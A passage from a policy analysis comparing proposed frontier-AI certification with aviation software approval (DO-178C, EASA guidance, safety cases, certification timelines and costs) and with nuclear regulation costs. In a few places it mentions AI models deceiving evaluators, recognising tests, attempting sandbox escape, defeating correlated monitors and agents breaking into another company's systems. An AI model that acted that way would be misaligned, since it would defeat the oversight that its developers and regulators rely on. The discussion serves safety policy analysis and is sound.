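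Statistical testing can still support more modest claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety systems for any greater reliability. Showing that a model fails less often than that on some well-defined task takes about 30,000 representative trials without a failure, which a developer could run in an afternoon.

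### Aircraft software would fail this test too

Regulators have never required the numerical proof from the people who write aircraft software. *Design for Validation* reports that the British authority certified the Airbus A320, the first modern fly-by-wire airliner, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. The DO-178C software standard offers no guidance on predicting failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

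Littlewood and Strigini thought this was a poor excuse. They wrote that regulators want a very low failure probability, can't prove that they have it, and so accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". Defenders of the standard later cited their paper to argue that regulators were right not to ask for a number nobody could supply.

The defenders have the stronger argument about aircraft, because the accident record suggests that the method works. But that record came from decades of flying after regulators had already accepted the method, so it doesn't show whether a similar method would work for a different technology. A law requiring the billion-hour figure for AI would be stricter than aviation law and would stop every frontier model. It would be fairer to ask whether a model could go through the same process as aircraft software.

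### DO-178C and the neural network

A neural network consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights. The program multiplies and adds, and the weights determine the output. DO-178C is well suited to the program, which engineers write, but poorly suited to the weights, which are set by training.

| What DO-178C asks for | A small network that reads runway signs | A frontier model |
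|---|---|---|
| Plans, version control, records of problems | Achievable | Achievable |
| Correct code for running the network | Achievable | Hard, since the chips and supporting software are very complex |
| Testable requirements | Yes: name the sign in the picture | Only for particular tasks |
| A requirement behind every part of the program | Not for individual weights | Not for individual weights |
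| Tests that exercise the code | Easy, but proves little | Easy, but proves little |
| No functions that nobody asked for | Limited by the short list of possible answers | No known way to show it |

A frontier model could meet the objective for code coverage without being meaningfully tested. In the earlier elevator example, the conditions were in the code, so tests that exercised the code also exercised the logic. A neural network does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so one prompt may run nearly every line of the program, and the developer could then truthfully report almost complete coverage. Researchers have proposed measuring which artificial neurons a test activates instead of which lines it runs, but nobody has shown that activating every neuron reveals a model's dangerous behaviour.

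Tracing fails for a related reason. Aviation engineers can name the requirement behind a line of code, but nobody can do that for any of a frontier model's enormous number of weights. The model also picks up abilities that its developers never specified, such as finding security holes. In aviation terms these are unintended functions, but they account for much of the model's value.

The hardest part of certifying a general-purpose model is writing testable requirements. A developer can write "refuse to give instructions for making nerve agents" and test it, but the public cares about a much broader requirement, "do nothing catastrophic in any conversation or task", and no finite list of tests follows from that.

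### What aviation accepts from machine learning

Aviation regulators have spent years working on how to certify neural networks far simpler than a chatbot. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that developers have shown machine learning to be compatible with the usual process only up to Level C, and only for selected applications, including a system that reads runway signs. Level C is for software whose failure would be serious but not deadly. For Levels A and B, engineers need new methods designed for AI.

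The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on what those methods should achieve. In the traditional process, engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests, forming a V-shaped diagram. EASA adds a second V for the learning, making a W. Developers must show that their training data represent the conditions the system will meet, bound how much worse the model may do on new data, verify the trained model, and then verify it again on the aircraft's hardware. The model must be stable throughout its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Christensen and colleagues note that statistical testing alone does not satisfy EASA, because no finite test set can cover a large input space.

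EASA's 2024 version covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and postpones coverage of AI that acts largely on its own. It also excludes models that keep learning in service and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Frontier developers rely heavily on this method. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart are writing a companion standard, known as ARP6983 or AS6983. Drafts have covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before approval. In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming.

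Their own work shows what strong assurance of a neural network looks like. They studied a simplified system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had a table of the right answers for every combination of distance, angle and other inputs, but the full-scale system's table is too big for an aircraft's computer. So they trained a small network to imitate the table, checked it against every entry, and stored the entries it got wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the computer checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The best networks got at least 97% of entries right by themselves, and the combination got all of them right.

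This works because the list of inputs is finite and the correct answer to each is known. A frontier model meets neither condition. If a model recognises 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts just ten fragments long, and most of them have no agreed correct answer. Mathematical proof doesn't help much either, since exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, according to Levy and Perl.

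Under the process reading, too, no frontier model could pass at Level A or B today, and even Level C would be difficult because there is no operational design domain to test against. A regulator could waive the objectives that don't fit, but those are the ones that connect the program to its requirements, and the rest mostly require good record-keeping.

A company could still use a frontier model in a dangerous setting by relying on a simpler system for safety. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that nobody's life depends on the complex software. For instance, a model might suggest drug doses while a short conventional program rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. That would be a sensible way to certify particular products, but it wouldn't work for a general assistant, because no short program can tell whether a page of chemistry or a thousand lines of code is dangerous.

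### Safety cases as the alternative

In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must argue that it shows the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a public chatbot. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. Experts decide which capabilities a model would need to cause such an event, and testers show that this model lacks them, with a margin for a year of improvements in how people use it.

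Nobody tests the one-in-ten-million figure, since doing so would take 30 million years by the 3/p rule. The figure rests on the experts' judgement about which abilities are dangerous. Aviation also relies on judgement about its software, but that judgement is backed by a long accident record.

The argument from inability also gets weaker as models improve. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company would struggle to argue that its best models can't break into other people's computers. The developer must then argue either that safeguards will stop the model or that the model won't try. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depends heavily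 on containment during training.

Specialists from older industries think AI researchers have adopted the name of the safety case without enough of the substance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and rely on tests having found nothing wrong. To show that an aircraft is safe, aerospace engineers can cite design decisions, made years earlier, that reduced particular hazards, as well as test results. A safety case written at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made.

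This criticism is right about the timing, but starting earlier would only partly fix the problem. An aerospace engineer can calculate how much strength a thicker wing spar adds. AI developers can remove weapons research from the training data, as Feakins and colleagues suggest, but they can't calculate how much safer that makes the model. A complete record of careful decisions is better than none, but a regulator would still have to guess how much those decisions improved safety.

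OpenAI moved towards the specialists' position in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

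OpenAI's September guidelines say developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, keep agent records that nobody can alter, and stop a run if a model recognises too often that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them could veto the run. But the managers all work for the developer, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of the finished model. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that they would be enough but thought that following them fully would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

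By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI concedes that this slows releases. It relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent harm. How much that helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If a sandbox and a monitor each stop 99% of escape attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If the same trick defeats both, as many as one in 100 could get through. The Knight and Leveson experiment gives reason to expect a rate worse than one in 10,000, especially when the monitor is an AI model trained in much the same way as the one it watches.

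### What a case can show now

A developer could make a respectable case today for a few limited claims. It could show that a model lacks the skills for a particular kind of biological attack, provided testers tried hard to bring those skills out. It could show that a filter stops nearly all the attacks anyone has thought of so far, or that a sandbox held through weeks of escape attempts by the developer's strongest models. It could also document that it followed its own rules, and outside auditors can check this.

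The case would be much weaker on whether the model behaves as well in use as it did in the tests. A capable model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, whereas elevator software can't distinguish a test flight from a scheduled one. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a more ordinary problem, from an Anthropic paper of November 2026. Many tests consist of a single prompt and measure how often the model refuses, which may miss what happens when a user rephrases a request over a long conversation. Developers can and should write longer tests, but they can't write one that rules out a deceptive model waiting for a better opportunity, which is close to the danger that worries Russell most.

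A standard built on such cases could, as in aviation, put the burden of proof on the developer, have outsiders review the evidence, require more evidence when the possible harm is more severe, and require a new review after a big change to the model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and it might write one like this. Most models could probably meet that standard after some delay.

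Calling the result "aviation-grade" would be misleading, though. The phrase makes people think of how rarely airliners crash, and no safety case for a frontier model can currently support that comparison. "Aviation-style" would be fair, because the institutions would be similar even though the evidence would not. If a statute demanded assurance equal to aviation's and a court applied the requirement literally, the regulator would also have to refuse every frontier model until researchers discovered how to produce the evidence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

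The comparison with aviation is weakest where developers judge a new model against the previous one. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI can at least use its tests to tell a worse model from a better one. Aircraft makers also prefer small changes to a proven design, but those designs have usually flown for years, while GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month.

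## How much time and money certification adds in aviation

Aircraft makers can produce evidence that AI developers can't, but doing so usually takes at least five years from the day they apply for certification. Castro's estimate of five to nine years for a new aircraft is about right as a total, but much too high as an estimate of the time that regulation adds. Manufacturers apply years before they have anything to fly, and they would have to design, build and test the aircraft even if nobody had to approve it.

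### From application to approval

Joby and Archer make small electric aircraft that take off vertically, and both plan to run them as air taxis. The total in the table runs from the application for the Joby and Archer aircraft, the 787 and the MAX 8, and from the public launch for the other two Boeings.

| Aircraft | Start | Approval | Total | First flight to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | March 2003 | August 2011 | 8.4 years | 20 months |
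| Boeing 737 MAX 8 | January 2012 | March 2017 | 5.1 years | 13 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX 10 | June 2017 | October 2026 | 9.3 years | 64 months |
| Boeing 777-9 | November 2013 | Expected in early 2027 | 13 years so far | 82 months so far |
| Joby S4 | October 2018 | No date announced | 8.1 years so far | Still testing |
| Archer Midnight | March 2020 | No date announced | 6.7 years so far | Still testing |

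The last column is a better but imperfect guide to what certification adds. It leaves out the work manufacturers do before the first flight, when they agree the rules and write much of the evidence, and it includes some test flying they would do anyway. When little went wrong, the last stage took one to two years. The MAX 8 completed that stage fastest, and two aircraft of that type later crashed.

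### What held up the late ones

Boeing planned to fly the 787 in August 2007 and deliver it in May 2008. It first flew in December 2009, and the first customer received one in September 2011. So 28 of the 40 months of delay came before the first flight. The main causes of those 28 months were shortages of fasteners, unfinished work from suppliers and a weakness where the wings join the body, all of which Boeing would have faced without any regulator.

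It is harder to tell how much of the MAX 10's delay was due to certification. Boeing meant the aircraft to enter service in 2020, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX-10 Deliveries*, but regulators grounded the MAX fleet from March 2019 to November 2020 after the crashes. The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021. The FAA did not allow certification flights until November 2023, when Boeing had already flown it more than 400 times, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA clears Boeing to start 737 Max 10 certification flights*.

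A rule change accounts for part of that wait. New requirements for the systems that warn crews of faults would have required major changes to the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but Congress allowed both to qualify under the old rules, according to AVweb's *MAX 10 Gets Certification Flight Test Nod*. Both aircraft also had a design fault in their engine de-icing systems, according to Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*. In January 2024, a production failure caused a panel to fly off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in mid-air, which led the FAA to look harder at everything Boeing did.

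When the FAA approved the MAX 10, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said it had taken "almost 10 years to get here" (KJZZ, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Nobody can say precisely how many of those years were due to the FAA. The agency did apply extra scrutiny, but Boeing's own failures had prompted it.

The 777X's delay also has several causes. Airlines expected the aircraft in 2020, and by July 2026 Boeing had flown the test fleet for more than 4,800 hours but finished only about half of the certification tests, according to Spider's Web's *Boeing 777X wreszcie nadlatuje. Gigantyczny samolot ma zmienić podróże na długich trasach* (2026). Military Aerospace's *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service* attributes the delay to engineering changes, supply-chain trouble and closer oversight. The FAA authorises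 the test flights in phases, and in June 2026 its head expected to certify the aircraft early in 2027, according to Up in the Sky's *Boeing-CEO over 777X* (2026).

One of the FAA's refusals shows why the label "regulatory delay" can be misleading. In December 2020, a 777X on a test flight pitched without a command from the pilots. The FAA cited this in 2021 when it declined to let certification flights start. Such a movement is potentially catastrophic, like the elevator failure in the earlier example, and the FAA could have saved time only by ignoring the fault.

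Staffing is the cause with the weakest evidence. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in 2010 that FAA approvals generally work well but can be costly for industry when they don't. General Aviation News (2010) reported two examples from a congressman who had requested the study. One company said that slow FAA field offices had delayed it by five years and cost it a million dollars. Another spent $1.2 million trying to get an operating certificate, gave up, and never learned why the FAA had taken so long. These examples show that such delays happen, but neither clearly involves the approval of an aircraft design, so they don't show how common the delays are in type certification.

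### When the rulebook doesn't exist yet

Air taxis are probably the closest match to frontier AI, because they are a new kind of product and the FAA had no standard ready for them. Joby applied to certify its air taxi in October 2018, but it didn't know exactly what it had to show until the FAA published the final criteria in March 2024, more than five years later. In 2022, the FAA had changed its mind about which category the aircraft belonged to.

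*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains how the FAA handles such cases. The agency assembles requirements from its existing rules for small aeroplanes, large aeroplanes and helicopters. It records each disputed point in an "issue paper", which sets out the question, the company's position and the eventual answer. The first issue paper, which fixes the requirements themselves, takes the longest. The designer proposes criteria and submits volumes of data to support them, the agency responds, and they repeat this until they agree.

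The missing rulebook was only part of the reason for the wait. In November 2026 Archer still had to make its first piloted transition from vertical to forward flight, according to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. No regulator could have certified an air taxi before it had done this. Archer had nevertheless become the first company to finish the third of the FAA's four phases, as Gulf News' *Air taxi takes off* (2026) reported in May. It began flying from Los Angeles at the end of November, according to Ryan's *Archer Begins Midnight Flight Testing in Los Angeles* (2026).

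Joby divides certification into five stages. Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* reports that by 30 October, Joby had done 83% of its work on the fourth stage and the FAA had done 78% of its share. If those percentages mean what they appear to, the FAA was only slightly behind Joby. FAA pilots will train on the aircraft in the first half of 2027 and then fly their own tests.

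Waiting for certification is expensive. Joby expected to use $385–415 million in cash in the second half of 2026, or about $800 million a year at that rate. Some of this pays for factories and other projects, but the company has to keep paying its staff while it waits.

Congress has considered a remedy, the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act. The bill would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving issue papers and 270 days to set expected time ranges for the main steps, including its own replies. A Senate committee made the time ranges "non-binding" before approving the bill in July 2026 with three votes against. If the FAA missed a time range, applicants would have to keep waiting. By August neither chamber had voted on the bill. If an AI certification law were amended in a similar way, developers could estimate the delay, but the law would not limit it.

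### What certified software costs

Good public figures on software are scarce. *Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) cites some from a report on aircraft radios by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They show how many lines of code each developer finishes per day under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. The third column converts these rates to labour.

| Software level | Lines per person per day | Working days per 1,000 lines |
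|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 83–333 |
| B | 8–20 | 50–125 |
| C | 15–40 | 25–67 |
| D | 25–64 | 16–40 |

At the middle of each range, a line of Level A code takes about six times as much work as a line of Level D code. Certification explains only part of the difference, because flight controls are also harder to program than cabin displays. Koopman adds that good teams write solid software for less dangerous uses at up to 16 lines a day. Compared with a rate of 16 lines a day, Level A code takes 1.3 to 5.3 times as much work per line.

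These numbers are consistent with a Brazilian company's project to write Level A software for a fly-by-wire system, which ran from June 2013 to December 2017. The company produced about 170,000 lines in 270,560 hours of work, or five lines per eight-hour day. The planners expected the project to take 31 months, but it took 54. Verification needed more people than programming (55 at the peak, compared with 45), which is unsurprising because 43 of the 71 objectives for Level A concern verification.

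At $100 an hour, the whole program would have cost about $27 million, or $160 a line. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for checking software mathematically, gives similar second-hand figures. It says a complex Level A system costs at least $25 million, costs about $100 a line, and takes at least five years of engineering.

Companies that sell certification services quote much lower figures. Hilderman, in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, puts the addition to initial software costs at 25–40%. That is a vendor's estimate, and it conflicts with his own breakdown. He says that Level D costs 15% more than ordinary commercial software and that Level C takes 35% more effort than Level D. Together these make Level C

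1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55

times as expensive as ordinary software, an increase of 55%, and Levels B and A cost more still. Hilderman, then at another supplier, also told Electronic Design's *DO-178B* that newcomers expected to pay 50–100% extra while experienced suppliers put it at 20%. Experience probably does help, but every AI developer would be a newcomer.

Even the higher cost figures are small for the largest developers. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for keeping a licensed assessor, would spend less than 0.3% of that on a $27 million certification. These figures are a poor guide to what certifying the network itself would cost, because DO-178C methods don't work on weights. But they suggest that if a workable method existed, frontier developers would worry much more about a five-year wait than about the cost.

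### Letting manufacturers check their own work

Approvals would take even longer if the FAA did not authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. These employees know the design better than any official could, but the company they are checking pays their salaries. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) already questioned how much the FAA took part in certification, although people still regarded the process as safe.

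Delegation went much further on the MAX 8. By late 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing's delegates, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. In Boeing's original design, the flight-control program that later caused the crashes could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, but FAA engineers and other key officials never learned of the change, so they relied on an assessment of a much weaker system than the one airlines flew.

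Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to make anyone amending an airliner's certificate disclose all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start, according to the text reprinted on CustomsMobile. Manufacturers must also keep reporting safety-critical information as the design develops, because the initial disclosure alone wouldn't have revealed a change Boeing made midway. The FAA now approves each delegate individually. It can't delegate findings about critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react, which is where Boeing's reasoning about the MAX failed.

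AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* says the MAX 10, after nearly 1,000 test flights, is the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements. That slightly overstates it, because the aircraft is exempt from the crew-alerting rule. In return, Boeing must fit better protection against false sensor readings to newly certificated 737s from October 2027, and airlines must have it on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* says the new process took five years, but Boeing was fixing its own faults for much of that time. The article also says Boeing recently regained the right to certify individual aircraft as they leave the factory, which is separate from approving a design.

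Too much delegation can also cause delays later. In 2024 GAO interviewed 14 people and organisations with a stake in aircraft exports. They said foreign regulators were asking for more data and taking unpredictable amounts of time, partly because they trusted FAA certification less. This affected every American manufacturer, including those that had nothing to do with the MAX.

An AI regulator would be under even more pressure to delegate, because the developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting companies check "their own homework", citing that approach's record in other industries. One possible compromise, based on the MAX case, is to let company staff run routine tests while the regulator examines the main assumptions itself and requires developers to report late changes. The regulator would still have a lot to examine,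 since a developer may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release.

### Five years late or five times slower

As in the earlier one-year example, approval only delays progress if developers can build the next model while they wait, but slows it if they can't. To compare other approval times, suppose a new generation takes b years to build and adds g points to Epoch AI's index, and approval takes a years. If building and approval overlap, the rate stays at

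g ÷ b points a year,

but everything arrives a years late. If approval must come before the next training run, the rate falls to

g ÷ (b + a) points a year.

With the earlier figures of six months and 7 points per generation, the results are:

| Approval time | Overlap: points behind | Overlap: points per year | No overlap: points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 14 | 12.0 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 14 | 9.4 |
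| 1 year | 14 | 14 | 4.7 |
| 5 years | 70 | 14 | 1.3 |

At Epoch AI's other estimate of 15 points a year, a five-year delay would leave the public's models 75 points behind the developers' best. The best score has risen by less than 50 points since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so this gap would be larger than the one between GPT-4 and today's best model. A 30-day review would leave the public about one point behind, a difference few users would notice.

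If developers can't work on the next generation while the last one awaits approval, a five-year approval allows one new generation every five and a half years, one-eleventh of today's rate. Over twenty years, the best public score would rise by about 25 points. If development and approval can overlap, it would rise by 210 points, all in the last fifteen years. In either case, the public would see no new models for the first five years, so during that time voters couldn't tell from the models on sale whether the law had delayed progress or nearly stopped it.

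Aviation rules let a manufacturer design new aircraft while others are still being certified. Boeing, for example, had the MAX 7, the MAX 10 and the 777X in certification at the same time. An AI law would allow the same overlap if it restricted only release, but not if it restricted training.

### What could break the model

Money is the weakest part of the overlap case. With a six-month generation and a five-year approval, a developer would build ten generations before it could sell the first. If each cost $2 billion, it would spend $20 billion before earning anything from new models. Sales of old models would cover some of this, but many investors would probably leave, and developers would build new models more slowly even though the law allowed them to keep up the pace. Developers would also lose five years of the public feedback they use to improve the next model, though they could use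 their unreleased models to help with research.

A shortage of reviewers might do less harm than it seems. With ten generations in the queue, the regulator would have to run ten reviews at once. If it could manage only three, a place would open every 20 months. The developer could skip generations and submit its latest model each time, which would be about 23 points better than the last one submitted. The public would get bigger improvements less often, but they would still average 14 points a year. This wouldn't work if the regulator refused to review such large improvements, and it might refuse, because a model that differs greatly from its predecessor is harder to assess.

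The figure for progress without overlap is probably too low. It is based on a gain of 7 points per generation however long a developer waits, but in five years chips would improve and researchers would find better training methods. If the next model gained 35 points instead of 7, the rate would be 6.4 points a year, still less than half of today's pace. Even that rate depends on the law letting researchers run the experiments that lead to better methods, and a strict gate on training might stop those experiments too.

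Failed reviews would slow progress further. If each one-year review had an even chance of passing and a rejected model had to go through another, approval would take two years on average. Progress without overlap would then fall from 4.7 points a year to 2.8. A quicker route for small changes, like aviation's amended certificates, would help, but it would also give developers a reason to keep adjusting an old model.

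The model also assumes that AI would otherwise improve at a constant pace. If AI research tools doubled that pace to 28 points a year, a five-year delay would leave the public 140 points behind, and a 90-day review would leave it 7 points behind, as much as AI gains in a generation at today's pace. A review period that looks harmless when Congress writes the law could become a serious delay within a few years, even if the regulator worked just as fast.

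## Whether regulation drove up the cost of nuclear power

Airlines can still buy new aircraft however long certification takes, so critics of AI certification often cite nuclear power instead, an industry that safety rules supposedly stopped without a ban. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and no American company began building another reactor until 2009. By then reactors had become extremely expensive. Regulation was one reason, but researchers have argued for decades about how much of the increase it explains.

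### Before and after Three Mile Island

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors that American utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The cost per kilowatt of capacity, adjusted for inflation and including financing, rose from about $700 for reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Construction times rose from about eight years to more than eleven.

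Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated what electricity from 99 American reactors cost to produce. They argued that anyone forecasting costs far from the historical median should have to justify the difference. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, support this argument. The MIT Climate Portal puts the Vogtle reactors' cost at around $15,000 per kilowatt and says they took seven years longer than planned, whereas most plants from the 1970s cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt in today's money.

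The accident may explain much of this. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., compares reactors finished before the accident with those still under construction when it happened. The second group had a median cost 2.8 times higher and took 2.2 times as long to build. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Pielke attributes the difference to rework and redesign under new safety rules.

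But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the accident. A reactor begun in 1974 counts as "before" only if its builders finished it within about five years, so slower projects fall into the "after" group whatever the accident did. Costs were also rising before the accident. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* looks at 48 reactors that utilities began building after 1966 and finished before Three Mile Island. Costs rose by 190% over that period.

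The industry's other troubles also began before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* traces rising cost estimates back to a March 1968 government report. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, report that utilities had made 40% of their eventual cancellations by the time of the accident. They don't deny that the accident raised costs, but they think the industry was already in decline. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

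After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities finished 51 reactors that were already under way, but construction of new ones ended. The best evidence that the accident made construction harder is that the amount of steel and concrete installed per hour of work fell sharply between 1979 and 1980.

### How a safety rule raises the cost of a reactor

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to divide the increase in construction costs among its causes. It splits the cost of one standard Westinghouse reactor into 61 categories and compares 1976 with 1987. The work needed to build the reactor changed over that period, although its design hardly did. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase.

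Suppose a new rule requires stronger pipe supports after a crew has installed half of them. The stronger steel may be the smallest expense. Engineers also have to redo their calculations, the crew has to replace the supports it has already installed, electricians due to work in the same room have to wait, and inspectors have to check everything again.

In 1988, the government's own cost database listed this kind of disruption as a cause of higher costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that it listed the spread of safety rules, constantly changing designs, rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale, which it attributed to the other factors. It did not give a separate cost for each.

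Other disruption had little to do with safety. In interviews, skilled workers at nuclear sites said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. A survey at six plants attributed 27% of the unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which is mostly a failure of management. Rules can still make such problems worse when they force a late design change, because that also disrupts the delivery schedule.

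Delay costs money even when nobody has to redo any work. If a utility spends evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate of r, the plant's cost on completion is its overnight cost multiplied by

(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT).

The table shows how much interest this adds:

| Interest rate | Five-year construction | Ten-year construction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 72% |

Doubling either the interest rate or the construction time adds about 16 percentage points, but doubling both adds 58. The interest bill therefore cannot be divided exactly between delays caused by a regulator and high interest rates.

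Estimates of how much interest added to costs also depend on how researchers treat inflation. Eash-Gates and colleagues say that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35% a decade earlier. Yet the Energy Information Administration attributed only a quarter of the inflation-adjusted increase to financing and other time-related costs, probably because much of the interest merely compensated lenders for inflation. Adjusted for inflation, interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981.

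Builders might have avoided some of the rework by repeating a standard design. American utilities mostly did not do this, and even plants with the same reactor differed in other ways. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that for three of the four most common reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Across the industry, cost more than doubled each time total capacity doubled.

### As low as reasonably achievable

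Critics of nuclear regulation also blame the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. American rules limit the dose a member of the public may receive from a licensed plant to one millisievert a year, about a third of the natural background. ALARA requires the operator to reduce the dose below that limit wherever the benefit justifies the cost.

The engineer Jack Devanney argues that regulation stops nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. If someone invents a cheaper reactor, the regulator can decide that more protection is now affordable, and therefore reasonable. Costs would then rise until nuclear power was no cheaper than its competitors.

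The written rules are less open-ended than that. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission valued each person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem of exposure for one person) at $1,000 when deciding whether a plant needed more equipment to reduce its emissions. By 2022 its standard figure had risen to $5,200, roughly in line with inflation. A filter that costs $20,000 a year and saves the neighbours two person-rem a year costs $10,000 per person-rem, so it would fail this test even if the operator could easily afford it.

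Inspectors and cautious engineers may still ask for more than the formula requires. Eash-Gates and colleagues do not separate the effect of ALARA from that of other safety rules, so Devanney's explanation is plausible but unmeasured. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider ALARA.

### France and the stable rulebook

If unstable rules were the main reason costs rose, costs should have stayed under control in France, where regulation was stable and public opposition had little influence. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in large batches from a proven American design. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, summarises his 2010 study of the programme. The costs below are in thousands of 1998 francs per kilowatt.

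| Series | Construction period | Reactors | Average construction time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–1979 | 6 | 63 months | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 1974–1985 | 18 | 65 months | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 1976–1987 | 10 | 67 months | 6.5 |
| P4 | 1977–1986 | 8 | 78 months | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 1979–1993 | 12 | 90 months | 8.4 |
| N4 | 1984–1999 | 4 | 126 months | 11.0–13.3 |

The French took 76 months on average to build a reactor, compared with 108 for the American reactors in Koomey and Hultman's sample. Yet French costs rose by a factor of 2.5, even excluding the N4 series. Between the CP0 and CP2 series, the cost rose by a third, although the design was much the same and construction took only four months longer.

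Grubler thinks safety improvements contributed only a little to the rise in costs. EDF wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state nuclear agency wanted a French design that would restore its technological leadership. Each change reduced the benefit of building the same design repeatedly. The N4, the first entirely French design, was the slowest to build and the most expensive.

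Official sources did not give the cost of each reactor, so Grubler inferred it from annual spending. Escobar Rangel and Leveque later used figures from the French national audit office and found that costs rose less and that EDF saved money when it repeated a reactor design. Koomey and colleagues object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs and counted only €13 billion of the €23 billion in interest that EDF had reported. Both sides find that costs rose in France, where the rules were stable, so regulatory turmoil can't be the whole explanation.

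### Where costs fell

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the broadest comparison, covering the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. South Korea imported large, proven reactors before it designed its own, and one utility designs, builds and runs them all.

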